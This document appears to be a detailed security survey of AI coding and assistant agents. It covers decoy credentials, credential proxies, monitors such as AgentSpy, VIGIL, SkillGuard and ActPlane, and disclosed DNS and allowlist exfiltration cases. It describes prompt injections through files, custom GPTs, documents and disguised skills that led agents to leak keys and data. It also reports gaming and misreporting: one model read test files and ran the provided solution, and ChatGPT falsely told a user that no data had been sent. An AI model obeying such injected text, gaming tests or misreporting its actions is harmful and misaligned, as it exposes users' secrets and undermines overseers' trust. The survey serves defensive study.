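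The system flagged 117 of the 129 attacks that succeeded on GPT-4o-mini. Rassul and Rashid also report catching 125 of 125 on GPT-5-mini, but this is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that no attack succeeded on that model. Most of the detections came from the allowlist. The fake credentials never triggered an alert in the standard tests, because the agents used their tools and never browsed the files where the credentials were. The fake credentials did catch attacks written specifically to steal credentials.

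Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a simple formula for how many decoys to plant. Suppose an agent can see *m* real credentials and *k* decoys, and a thief takes one at random. If the detector misses a leaked decoy with probability β, the chance of catching the theft is

*k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − β).

With one real payment key, four decoys and a detector that misses 5% of leaks, the chance of catching a thief who picks one key at random is 4/5 × 0.95, or 76%. The formula assumes the thief can't tell the keys apart. If the project's code reveals which key the payment service accepts, the chance can fall close to zero. Chauhan and Revankar therefore generate decoys that imitate the format and character patterns of real keys. Their detector made no errors, but they tested it on too few scenarios to estimate its miss rate, β, reliably.

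An attacker may also ignore decoys because something better is available. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) set up a mock service with a debugging page that leaked a real key, and placed decoys elsewhere. A small language model acting as the attacker took the real key and never touched a decoy. This result came from only two sessions, one for each arrangement of decoys, but it led Ghifiardi to put a decoy on the debugging page and run 60 more sessions with another small model.

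| Debugging page | Agent exported the protected records | Service cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Contains a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak prevented every theft in the test. The decoy prevented no additional thefts, but it added an alert that identified the attacker and let the service cut it off. The agents already knew where the debugging page was, so the test is weak evidence of how often an agent would find a decoy by itself.

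Ghifiardi also found that an agent doing legitimate work can use a decoy, contrary to the premise that nobody has a legitimate reason to. In a test with several agents, one had a legitimate task and the correct key in its instructions, but it fetched the debugging page, used the decoy key it found there instead, and lost its access. In another test, a legitimate agent saw the decoy and left it alone. The mistake may be rarer with larger models, but a company whose agents look for credentials to solve problems should expect some false alarms. Ghifiardi recommends a response that is easy to reverse, such as blocking the agent for 15 minutes.

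In other trials, the agent acts as an intruder in someone else's network. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (2025) reports that combining decoys with other traps protected all 11 of its test machines. Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, ran ten frontier models against a live Amazon cloud environment. It says that in 95.9% of the runs that ended in a compromise, decoys gave a warning before the attack succeeded. By the company's count, telling the attacking model that decoys might be present reduced full compromises from 20% to 3%.

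Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) shows the limits of decoys more clearly. With ordinary decoys in place, attacking agents still reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs. After Tracebit added nine more traps, such as a fake report that described the real targets as decoys, the figure fell to 13 of 70. OpenAI's Astra model still succeeded in 8 of its 10 runs, and Tracebit says more capable models are harder to deceive. Tracebit is a vendor testing its own methods, but its poor result for ordinary decoys agrees with Ghifiardi's.

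OpenAI recommended decoys to defenders in an August 2026 talk, which Cox (2026) quotes in *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach*. Cox, who writes for Tracebit, suggests giving each container its own decoy so that an alert identifies the container the agent broke into. *Honeypots for AI Agents* notes that a decoy covers only the place where someone planted it and triggers only after the agent has misbehaved.

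### Anthropic's phishing exercise

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, the employee received the prompt in an email that looked like a colleague's request for help. Claude stole cloud credentials in 24 of 25 tries, but this shows how effective one well-crafted prompt was, not how easily Claude Code gives up credentials in general.

This result differs sharply from those for instructions that arrive in outside text. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, rising to 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. In the exercise, the instruction came from the user, and Anthropic says a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing.

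Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the upload regardless of intent and by keeping the credentials folder out of Claude's reach. The reasoning is convincing, but the conclusion is a little too broad, because Prempti's default rules also block an agent from opening cloud credentials, whoever gave the instruction, at least when the agent requests the file directly. None of these controls depends on judging whether the request is suspicious.

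After the exercise, employees shared the working prompt on Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. Anthropic added a canary string to the thread. This distinctive piece of text served the same purpose as a decoy credential, letting the company notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Keeping the real key outside the sandbox

When the agent needs to use a key, a proxy can add the key to outgoing requests. According to NVIDIA's *Providers*, the company's sandbox software OpenShell starts by putting a placeholder where the agent's programs expect to find the key. The proxy later replaces the placeholder in a request with the real key.

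The proxy first checks that the network policy allows this program to contact this destination, and that the key belongs to that particular host, port and path. Suppose the policy permits both GitHub and a site for uploading files. If the agent sends its GitHub placeholder to the upload site, the proxy refuses the request and logs a security finding, which serves as a useful alarm, much like a decoy. The log entry doesn't include the key or the placeholder.

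NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime prevents AI agents from stealing API keys* (2026) claims that OpenShell prevents agents from stealing keys through outbound calls. It describes the design but reports no test. The design supports the claim for keys that OpenShell manages, but not for a key left in the project folder. OpenShell's proxy can't insert keys into traffic it can't read as ordinary web requests. It also doesn't alter what a service sends back, so a secret in a reply would still reach the agent. Docker offers a similar arrangement for its sandboxes, but substitutes keys only over HTTPS.

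nolabs' *nono*, an open-source sandbox, also restricts what each tool can do with a key. An ordinary sandbox has one policy for the agent and everything it starts. With nono, the developer can give a tool such as GitHub's command-line program its own sandbox, with separate files, network rules and credentials. The developer might allow it to read the issues in one repository and refuse every other request, even though the real token would permit more. For the SSH example, a policy can let Git start SSH while the agent itself can't.

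The tool receives what nolabs calls a phantom credential. In Help Net Security's *Nono*, the company's co-founder Luke Hinds says that a trusted proxy outside the sandbox fetches the real credential from secure storage, such as the system keychain, and adds it only to the request for the approved service. The tool's authority expires when the call finishes. According to the documentation for nono's proxy, each session also has its own random token, which programs must present to use the proxy.

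Stand-ins also make decoys more effective. If a sandbox holds no real credentials, *m* = 0 in Chauhan and Revankar's formula, so any key a thief takes is a decoy and the chance of detection is 1 − β. Their prototype keeps the real credentials with the program that runs the tools and shows the model only decoys.

### Monitoring what the agent does with its access

An agent that never sees the payment key can still use the payment service. If the key permits refunds, a hijacked agent could send a refund request with the placeholder, and the proxy would add the real key as designed. No program would have read a secret, and no decoy would have been triggered. The agent could also look up customers' records and send them to another permitted address.

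A policy like nono's can reduce this risk by allowing the tests to create trial payments and refusing refunds. The policy works only as far as the developer can predict which requests the task needs, and some harmful requests look the same as useful ones. The developer therefore needs a log of each request that used the key, showing which program made it, the action requested and how much data came back. The payment service's records are a good check on this log, because the agent can't edit them from inside the sandbox.

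The stand-in makes it easier to respond if something goes wrong. Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's keychain and gives the virtual machine a token with narrower permissions for that session. Anthropic can revoke the token without revoking the user's own access. The developer in the library example could also cut off the agent without replacing the payment key, but would still have to reverse any refunds.

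## Experiments that recorded agents at the operating-system level

Sysdig and the Falco team have described rules for catching agents that read secrets, but neither has published error rates. Academic researchers have begun to measure error rates by giving agents set tasks, with and without an attack, and counting what a recorder catches. Bühler and colleagues tested AgentSpy this way in October 2026. Their tests were small but covered both malicious skills and ordinary work.

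### How AgentSpy records a run

AgentSpy runs each task in a fresh micro-VM that starts from the same copy of Ubuntu. A program inside the VM installs the software the task needs before it starts the recorders, which keeps the many downloads and file changes from installation out of the record. It then runs the agent, stops the recorders and collects the logs. If the agent crashes or runs out of time, AgentSpy still keeps the log, because an unfinished run can show misbehaviour.

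To study how an agent works, AgentSpy uses auditd, the standard Linux audit service, and Zeek, a network monitor that supplies the host names for numeric addresses. A converter called laurel makes the audit log easier to analyse. To look for attacks, AgentSpy uses only Falco. The researchers replaced Falco's default rules, which King and colleagues had found little better than guessing, with their own.

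In an example from Bühler and colleagues, a citation-checking skill with one malicious instruction uses a script to steal private keys. The trajectory shows only that a script ran and finished successfully, while the system calls show a program opening the user's private SSH key and then connecting to a host unrelated to the task. The script also did the check the user expected, so the result did not reveal the theft.

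The system-call record can also show that a script did nothing suspicious. In one run without an attack, the agent started a script to search Google Scholar. The trajectory contains only the command and an error message, but the system calls show that the script read its own file, contacted no host and opened none of the task's files.

### Obligations and prohibitions

Bühler and colleagues distinguish obligations, things an agent should do, from prohibitions, things it must never do. In the library example, the agent should run the test suite after the upgrade and must not read the developer's private SSH keys. One system call is enough to show that it broke the prohibition, but nobody can tell that it skipped the tests until the run ends, since it might still run them.

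AgentSpy raises an alert when an agent breaks a prohibition, but gives a score for an obligation, such as the share of a skill's files that the agent used. A developer has to interpret the score, because a task may have several good solutions. Neither check can replace the other, because an agent can ignore the skill its developer supplied without breaking a prohibition, and one that follows a malicious skill may meet its obligations while stealing a key.

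The prohibitions fall into four classes:

- reading credentials and other secrets
- changing or deleting files outside the agent's workspace
- running programs from untrusted locations, or gaining privileges
- contacting hosts that are not on the task's allowlist

Each rule checks one system call, for example to see whether it opens a file in the SSH folder other than a public key. Each alert lists the rule, the process, its command line and its working folder. The rules refer only to general features of a computer, such as system files and the usual places for credentials, so they apply to any task.

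They can also miss credential misuse and flag legitimate use. AgentSpy permits reads inside the workspace, so it would not flag an agent that read the payment key in the library example unless a program then contacted an unlisted host. It would raise an alert when Git used the developer's SSH key to submit the finished upgrade, unless the developer had made an exception for that task.

Rules that test one call at a time can't check many of the instructions that developers give agents. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the instruction files of 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 statements that require, forbid or put conditions on an action. Of these, 29% could be checked from a single event, such as a command or a connection, 38% depend on the contents of a file, and 17% depend on how the agent reasons or writes.

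The remaining 16% depend on several events. One example, which fits the payment key well, is the rule that data from a project's settings file must not reach the network. Neither reading the file nor connecting to the network breaks that rule by itself.

### The test on malicious skills

*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 202 cases, each of which combines an ordinary task with a skill that contains a harmful instruction. Bühler and colleagues used cases in which the instruction is to run a harmful script, because the trajectory reveals least about those. They picked one case from each of the five attack categories, out of eight, that can work this way: data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and backdoors.

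Codex, running GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, attempted each case five times with the instruction and five times without it. The harmful script stayed in the skill's folder in the runs without the instruction. The benchmark leaves a marker file when the script runs, so the researchers could tell without AgentSpy whether an attack had happened.

| Condition | Runs | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction present, attack carried out | 18 | 14 | 4 |
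| Instruction present, attack not carried out | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Instruction removed | 25 | 0 | 25 |

All 14 alerts were correct, so precision is 1.00. Recall is 14/18, or 0.78. All four misses were in one category, whose effects stayed inside the permitted workspace.

The recall figure gives limited information about AgentSpy's rules because it also depends on how often the agent carried out each attack. AgentSpy caught four of the attacks every time they ran and the fifth never. With the same rules, recall would have been 14/19, or 0.74, if the agent had carried out the fifth attack in all five runs, and 14/15, or 0.93, if it had done so only once. Repeating a case shows how consistently the agent behaves, but gives little evidence of how well the rules cover other attacks of the same type. Of the 76 cases that Schmotz and colleagues sort by category, 26 are data theft and 13 are backdoors,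 while AgentSpy's test included one of each.

The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but the evidence for it is also limited. Bühler and colleagues report no false positives across 50 runs, but only the 32 runs without an attack could have produced one. With none in 32 runs, the true false positive rate could still be nearly 9% at the 95% confidence level. The runs also came from only five tasks, none of which can have required a private SSH key, or the rule would have fired. Agents on the customer machines that Sophos monitored often had legitimate reasons to access credentials, so the same rules would probably raise many more false alarms there.

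AgentSpy is also meant for checking a skill before adopting it. In the seven runs where the agent did not carry out the attack, AgentSpy was right not to raise an alert, but a developer would have received a clean report on a malicious skill. Counting those runs, a single trial would have exposed the skill in 14 of 25 cases, or 56%. Running several trials would expose more of the skills whose attacks the rules can detect.

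An ordinary sandbox blocks the first forbidden action, so the later steps of an attack never happen and leave no evidence. AgentSpy lets the attack finish inside the micro-VM. It starts from a task that the agent uses the skill to solve, whereas SkillDetonate, which also runs skills before installation, starts from the skill itself.

### What agents did on tasks they passed

The other main experiment involved no attackers. It used tasks from *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which come with skills, tests to grade the result and a scripted solution. Bühler and colleagues ran 77 of the 87 tasks three times with each of three models, all in Codex, and recorded which commands, files and hosts each run used.

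They compared runs with a similarity score. For each type of resource, AgentSpy calculates the share that each item makes up of the total. If *p* and *q* are one item's shares in two runs, the similarity is

Σ min(*p*, *q*) / Σ max(*p*, *q*),

with the sums taken over all the items. Suppose an agent makes three-quarters of its connections to a package registry and a quarter to a documentation site, and in a second run connects only to the registry. The similarity of the hosts is 0.75/1.25, or 0.6. The overall score averages the results for commands, files and hosts.

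Three runs of the same task scored higher than a set that included runs of another task in 92.2% of comparisons. The test was easy because the other task was always the one whose skills differed most. The result shows that the score can be used to distinguish very different tasks, but not that it could be used to identify one hijacked run among normal runs of the same task.

In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed every test. Two of the researchers independently read AgentSpy's reports on these runs and looked for activity unrelated to the task. They marked a combination if any of its three runs contained such activity.

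| | GPT-5.6-Terra | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three runs passed | 40 | 27 | 21 | 88 |
| Unrelated activity | 2 | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| – Unrequested network access | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| – Reading the test files | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| – Exploring the environment | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Some combinations had more than one type of activity, so the last three rows add up to more than 16. The overall rate was 18%, but it ranged from 5% for GPT-5.6-Terra to 41% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Only DeepSeek's model read test files, and in one run it did so before writing its solution. In two other tasks, it ran the scripted solution instead of working out the answer.

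The two readers disagreed on only two of the 88 combinations, but what counts as "unrelated" is still debatable. Their example of unrequested network access comes from a task to find invented references in a bibliography. The agent had found only approximate matches in a citation database, so it searched for the titles on DuckDuckGo and Bing. That seems a reasonable way to check whether a paper exists, but it also sent the titles to two companies the developer had not mentioned, which would matter if the bibliography were confidential. The eight cases are best understood as unexpected destinations that a developer might want to know about, and some were probably harmless.

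The readers also found 15 combinations in which the agent got the right answer without the skill's help, mostly because it ignored some or all of the skill's files. In the bibliography task, the skill recommended checking each reference's unique identifier, but the agent searched for titles instead. A developer who installs a skill to make the agent follow a particular procedure therefore can't infer from a correct answer that the agent followed it.

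These findings show that passing tests is weak evidence of good behaviour, but the experiment compared AgentSpy only with the tests, so it doesn't show how much system-call recording adds to the trajectory. If an agent opens a test file with an ordinary command, the trajectory will usually show that too. When the readers were unsure what an agent was trying to do, they consulted the trajectory.

All of AgentSpy's experiments used Codex. Other harnesses offer different tools and give the model different instructions, so their rates of unrelated activity may differ. The recording method should transfer to them more easily, since any agent on Linux has to make system calls.

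### The cost of recording

Bühler and colleagues timed 12 combinations of task and model, running each ten times with monitoring and ten times without. They found no statistically significant slowdown. The monitored runs had a faster median time in 8 of the 12 comparisons. Monitoring can't have caused this, and it reflects how much an agent's running time varies between runs.

The test could have missed a sizeable slowdown. On one of the security tasks, the median time rose by about a third with Falco running, from 107 seconds to 141, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers calculate that confirming differences as small as those they observed would have required between 30 and 18,200 runs per condition. Their conclusion that users are unlikely to notice the overhead is plausible, but the timings don't establish it.

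Cui and colleagues measured small delays for Agent-Warden by timing a fixed sequence of process and file operations over 90 rounds, without a language model. Their result is better evidence, although their recorder is different from AgentSpy's.

### Effects after the run

AgentSpy shuts down its virtual machine when the run ends, so it can't observe the later effects of a changed file. Cui and colleagues tested a recorder designed to capture such effects. In their test, a script started by the agent wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring program on the same computer read the file later. An application-level trace contained the agent's own steps but nothing that linked them to the later read. The kernel record contained the whole chain in all 120 runs, across two versions of the recorder and two types of processor.

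The perfect score came from one prepared scenario with a known answer, so it shows that the recorder works consistently but doesn't measure how often it would trace effects in ordinary use. When a program ends, Agent-Warden also links the parent process to whatever influenced the program, even if the parent never used the result. This preserves evidence about short-lived programs but can create false links.

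Bao and colleagues split one of their two test cases across two agent sessions. The agent changed an instruction file in the first session and followed the changed instructions in the second. A developer who checks only the session where the damage occurred could blame the wrong prompt.

### Checking a skill against its specification

VIGIL, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, describe, checks each tool call before it takes effect and can block it. It compares the agent's actions with the skill's own written rules. (A different system, *VIGIL* (2026), defends against malicious instructions in tool descriptions and results.)

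Databricks, for example, publishes a skill that tells the agent to stop if a command-line program is missing or out of date. In one run, the version check did not return an acceptable version, but the agent used the program anyway. The agent violated the skill's instructions by running a command without a successful check before it, although each command was allowed on its own.

To detect this, VIGIL first converts the tool calls so far into a list of events, each with an action, named arguments, an outcome and a summary of the output. A language model then translates the skill's rules into logical statements about those events, such as "every deployment must follow a successful version check". Finally, a program called a solver checks whether those statements can all be true given the events. If they can't, VIGIL identifies the call responsible. It can enforce prohibitions and preconditions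 immediately, but like AgentSpy it has to wait until the end of the run to judge most obligations.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 72 runs that violated a skill's rules and 80 that did not, drawn from SkillsBench and Skill-Inject. They compared it with AgentSpec and Progent, which check one proposed action at a time, and with a language model that read the whole trajectory.

| Method | Violations found, of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, of 80 |
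|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |

VIGIL's recall is about 96%, its precision about 90% and its false positive rate 10%. It does much better than the single-action methods because many of the rules concern the order of events. But the researchers kept a violation in the test set only if they could identify it from the trace, so the recall covers only violations that tool calls can reveal. VIGIL can't inspect what happens inside an opaque script, which caused at least one of its three misses. System-call recording shows the files such a script accesses and the connections it makes.

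The precision would also fall in ordinary use, where violations would be rarer than in the test, in which almost half of the runs contained one. If 10 runs in 1,000 contained a violation, VIGIL would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 99 harmless runs, so only about one alarm in eleven would be correct. Some false alarms came from the translation step. In one case, it dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about changing many calendar entries at once, and VIGIL flagged the rescheduling of a single event.

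The researchers also tried VIGIL on 216 runs of skills published by companies and open-source projects. It raised 44 alerts, and they confirmed 34. Most involved carelessness rather than attacks. A set of NVIDIA skills put no limit on retries, so an agent kept resubmitting expensive computing jobs. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. A Cloudflare set included an example that contradicted the set's own rule on secrets, and the agent exposed a secret by following the example. The study replaced outside programs with harmless stand-ins, so it shows which calls VIGIL would have blocked but not how agents would have responded to the refusals.

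VIGIL added 4.4 seconds per run on average, nearly all of it for the translation. A larger limitation is that it depends on the specification. A skill's own rules help when the agent strays from them, but they offer little protection if the skill's author meant harm, in which case the operator has to supply their own rules.

### Checking a skill against its permissions

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) borrows its approach from Android, where each app declares the permissions it needs. It attaches to every skill a list of permissions, such as reading files or sending data to a website. A hook compares each tool call with the list and allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

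Before a shell command runs, SkillGuard also uses a small read-only agent to predict which permissions the command and any scripts it refers to will need. This partly makes up for the usual inability of hooks to monitor what happens inside scripts. However, the agent bases its prediction on the code, whereas a kernel recorder observes what the script does.

Pan and colleagues tested it with Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI on 50 cases with obviously malicious instructions and 50 in which the malicious instructions blended into the skill.

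| | Without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Blended attacks that succeeded | 53 of 150 (35.3%) | 31 of 150 (20.7%) |
| Blatant attacks that succeeded | 55 of 150 (36.7%) | 27 of 150 (18.0%) |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 108 of 124 (87.1%) | 100 of 124 (80.6%) |

SkillGuard cut the number of successful attacks nearly in half. With it, Codex completed 32 tasks instead of 40, and no other agent completed fewer. Agents used about 25% more tokens on average. Codex took nearly twice as long because it looked for another way after a refusal, while Claude Code finished sooner because it tended to stop early.

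The researchers approved every declared permission automatically, whereas an attentive user might have refused some, which would have stopped more attacks. But they also wrote the permission lists themselves from the safe versions of the skills, which may have blocked attacks that would succeed in practice. An attacker who publishes a skill could declare whatever permissions the attack needs, and the user would have to notice that the list was too long.

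SkillGuard also fails when an attack needs only permissions that the skill already has. An email skill has to be able to send email, so SkillGuard can't tell from the permission alone whether a message is one the user wanted or one that leaks their correspondence. Limits on destinations would help with some of these attacks, but not when the harm lies in what the agent writes into a document it is allowed to edit.

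### Recording compared with enforcement

ActPlane, by Zheng and colleagues, observes an agent's actions in the kernel and can block them. The agent or its operator can write rules that the kernel enforces, and ActPlane labels files and processes so that a rule can depend on earlier events. It could therefore stop data in the settings file from reaching the network, even if a script read the file. The agent receives an explanation when an action is blocked, and it can't weaken rules that the operator loaded before the agent started.

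| | AgentSpy | VIGIL | SkillGuard | ActPlane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | System calls and network traffic | Tool calls | Tool calls and an inspection of scripts | System calls |
| Standard | General rules | The skill's specification and operators' rules | The skill's permissions | Rules from the agent or operator |
| Can block an action | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On 361 personal-assistant tasks, ActPlane prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it. It increased agents' running time by 1.9% and the time to compile a large program by up to 8.4%. The 74% figure is not comparable with AgentSpy's recall or SkillGuard's reduction in attacks, because the tests used different tasks and counted different things.

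A false alarm does more harm when the monitor can block actions. If AgentSpy wrongly flags the SSH login in the library example, the developer spends a few minutes reading an alert, but a monitor that blocked the login would stop the agent from submitting the upgrade, and the agent might then look for another way to submit it.

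## Data leaving through DNS and permitted addresses: disclosed cases and proposed defences

Data can leave even a tightly restricted sandbox in two ways. A program can put the data in a domain name and look it up through DNS, without making a forbidden connection, or it can send the data to an address on the allowlist. Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of leak in widely used products.

A connection filter acts too late to stop data leaking through DNS. By the time it refuses the connection, the resolver may already have passed the domain name to an outsider's server. The server's reply returns along the same path, so the outsider can also send instructions into the sandbox.

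DNS lookups often stay open because the sandbox needs them to find its permitted addresses. Borges and Miani (2026) point out in *UFU-Do53-EXF and UFU-DoH-EXF* that many organisations also restrict DNS less than other outgoing traffic.

### Four products that let lookups out

Between May 2025 and May 2026, researchers reported or published this gap in four products. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* covers Anthropic's coding agent. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) covers the container where ChatGPT runs code. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter's 'Sandbox' mode allows DNS queries* (2026) covers a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude's Sandbox* covers the environment where Anthropic's Claude app runs code.

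| Product | Report to the vendor | Fix | Vendor's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 26 May 2025 | 6 June 2025 | A flaw |
| AgentCore | 1 September 2025 | 15 April 2026 | Intended behaviour, until the fix |
| Claude's code sandbox | 28 November 2025 | By 12 December 2025 | A flaw |
| The same, after the gap returned | 29 May 2026 | Zenity gives no date | A known flaw |
| ChatGPT | Check Point gives no date | 20 February 2026 | A problem it had already found |

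### Claude Code

Johann Rehberger, the security researcher behind Embrace The Red, found the gap in Claude Code when its main protection was to ask the developer before running a shell command. To avoid constant prompts, it ran some commands without asking, including a few network diagnostic tools that look up domain names. It also read files in the project folder without asking. Text hidden in a file could therefore get the agent to read an API key from a settings file, such as the payment key in the library example, and leak it in a DNS lookup without the developer seeing an approval request.

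Anthropic's advisory, which GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) reproduces, attributes the vulnerability to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands". NIST's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists a severity score of 7.1 out of 10 and reports that Anthropic has since forced users of the affected versions to update.

Rehberger had proposed that Claude Code ask for approval before it runs the diagnostic tools. That prevents the tools from running silently, but it leaves the decision to a developer who may be used to approving requests.

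### ChatGPT

ChatGPT runs Python code in a container that can't connect to the internet directly, but Check Point found that DNS lookups from the container still reached the outside. A single malicious prompt, which an attacker might advertise online as a productivity trick, could make ChatGPT leak the user's later messages and uploaded files through these lookups. An attacker could also put the instructions in a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that one person configures and others use, so that the victim wouldn't have to paste anything.

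In Check Point's demonstration, a user gave a "personal doctor" GPT a file of laboratory results, and the GPT sent the patient's name and its medical assessment to the researchers' server. ChatGPT normally shows a dialog when a custom GPT sends data to another service, but none appeared here. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. According to Check Point, the model assumed the container could not send data out, so it did not treat the DNS lookup as a transfer. A reviewer who shared that assumption could also have missed the leak when reading the code in the trajectory.

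According to Check Point, OpenAI confirmed it had already identified the underlying problem internally. The Hacker News adds that there is no evidence of malicious use, but it doesn't say who looked or which records they checked.

### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AgentCore is an AWS service for running agents, and its Code Interpreter runs the code they write. Customers choose one of three network modes for the interpreter. Public mode gives it full internet access, and VPC mode connects it to the customer's private network in Amazon's cloud. AWS originally advertised the third, sandbox mode, as "complete isolation with no external access".

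BeyondTrust, a security company, found that code in sandbox mode could look up any public domain name. In its first test, the connection seemed to fail inside the sandbox, but the lookup reached the researchers' server. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the same gap to AWS eleven weeks later.

The potential damage depended on the interpreter's permissions in the customer's account. BeyondTrust points out that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every file in the account's S3 storage and every secret in its secrets manager. A customer who believed that nothing could leave the sandbox had little reason to narrow those permissions.

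AWS reproduced the problem within days and deployed a fix on 1 November 2025, but withdrew it "due to other factors". In December it decided to change the documentation instead. AWS said publicly that the service was "operating as expected" because sandbox mode needs DNS lookups to reach S3, and it referred customers who want complete isolation to VPC mode. It had nonetheless given the report a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. AWS closed the gap a month after BeyondTrust published its findings, although BeyondTrust's page still has older advice describing the gap as open.

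BeyondTrust had the better argument, because reaching S3 requires looking up only Amazon's own names. Gebala, in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, describes a test on 26 April 2026 in which sandbox mode could still find and connect to S3 but could no longer look up outside names. AWS could therefore close the gap without removing the S3 access its customers wanted.

AWS has also weakened its claim about sandbox mode, which its *Resource management* now describes as having "limited external network access to AWS services". AWS offers customers an automated check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, that tests whether an interpreter uses a private network mode. Interpreters in sandbox mode fail it, as do those in public mode.

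### Claude's code sandbox

The sandbox in the Claude app blocked web traffic correctly, but programs could look up domain names before its proxy applied any rules. In Zenity's demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarise a document stored in Google Drive. The document, which looked like a company policy on AI use, told Claude to test whether its sandbox blocked outside traffic. When Claude ran the test, it sent a message from the conversation to the researchers.

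Anthropic confirmed the flaw within a week, and Zenity's test on 12 December 2025 showed that lookups no longer left the sandbox. In May 2026, Zenity found that lookups were leaving the sandbox again because a newer deployment had reintroduced the flaw. Another researcher had already reported it.

This time Zenity used DNS lookups both to send commands into the sandbox and to receive the results. The attack began when Claude opened a data file that contained hidden code. The user's only clue would have been that Claude took unusually long to answer. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate because blocking outgoing lookups would stop the commands as well as the leak. That reasoning is sound, but the gap had returned, which suggests that Anthropic's release process did not test for it.

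A refused connection in such a test proves little, because the connection also failed in BeyondTrust's first test. A failed lookup is better evidence but still not conclusive, since the name may have reached an outside server that didn't answer. The surest method is to look up a name in a domain that the tester controls and read the log of that domain's server. The researchers confirmed the gaps this way, and an operator can repeat the test after every update.

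### How much a disclosure proves

Each report proves that a gap existed when someone tested it, but doesn't show whether attackers used it. Several people found the AgentCore and Claude gaps independently, so those gaps can't have been very hard to find. A leak through DNS triggers no failed login or blocked upload, so a victim would have no obvious reason to investigate. To count such leaks, a vendor would have to search old resolver logs, if it had kept them, for domain names that carried data.

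The disclosures also don't show how common the gap is. Researchers seldom publish when they fail to find a way out, so the four affected products could be most of the market or a small part of it. The demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not how often. They used prepared documents and prompts, and some early attempts failed because the model refused.

### Claude Cowork and the approved address

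In the Claude Cowork case, the data left through a connection the sandbox was supposed to allow. Anthropic attributes the discovery to an outside disclosure without naming the source, but its account matches PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. PromptArmor, a company that assesses the risks of AI products, published its demonstration two days after Cowork's release as a research preview. Willison (2026) linked to it on 14 January in a post of the same title.

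PromptArmor's user connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a file disguised as a skill for analysing them. The file contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload a loan document to Anthropic's file service, which stored it in the attacker's account. Cowork never asked for approval. The user could have read the whole request by expanding the record of the running command, but would have had to understand it.

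Anthropic advised users at the time to watch for suspicious actions. Willison considered this unfair to people who don't program, and he was right, because even an expert might not have found it odd for Claude to contact Anthropic.

Rehberger had reported the same weakness in the Claude app in October 2025, before Cowork existed. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. Five days later, Anthropic agreed that such reports were in scope and blamed a mistake in its process. Rehberger had suggested that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. The weakness was still there when PromptArmor published in January.

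Anthropic's eventual fix, the proxy that checks for the session's own token, is close to Rehberger's suggestion. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Cowork's requests are indistinguishable from any other customer's when they reach Anthropic's servers. However, code that took over the virtual machine could interfere with the proxy more easily than if the proxy ran outside it.

### Why the log looks normal

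A typical network log would have recorded the Cowork theft as a successful request to Anthropic's own address. The key was valid, so the server accepted the request. AgentSpy's network rule would not have raised an alert either, because the address was permitted.

Anthropic's remark that such logs leave "no after-the-fact signal to find" is true if they record only the destination and the outcome, but a more detailed log could have held a signal. The upload was abnormal only in that its key belonged to an account other than the user's. If the log had included a harmless identifier for each key, such as an account number, an investigator could have searched for uploads to other accounts. The new proxy also checks whether the key belongs to the user's account, but early enough to refuse the request.

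Some cases have no such telltale detail. If an agent posts confidential text to a public page through the user's own account, the address, the account and the function are all legitimate, so a monitor would have to read the text to detect the leak.

### What an allowlist entry permits

The Cowork case led Anthropic to describe an allowlist entry as a capability grant. Cowork needs access to an address to query its model, and that address also provides a file service. Allowing the address therefore let Cowork upload files to strangers' accounts, which nobody had decided it should be able to do.

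Developers' allowlists contain many such entries. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of how coding agents behave under strict security rules, blocks all domains except 205, on a list adapted from the defaults for Claude Code on the web. The paper presents this as a hardened setup, which it is by the standards of software development. Someone would still have to find out what an outsider can store, publish or read at each of the 205 domains. Rehberger suspected that other addresses on the Claude app's default list allowed leaks similar to the one through Anthropic's address.

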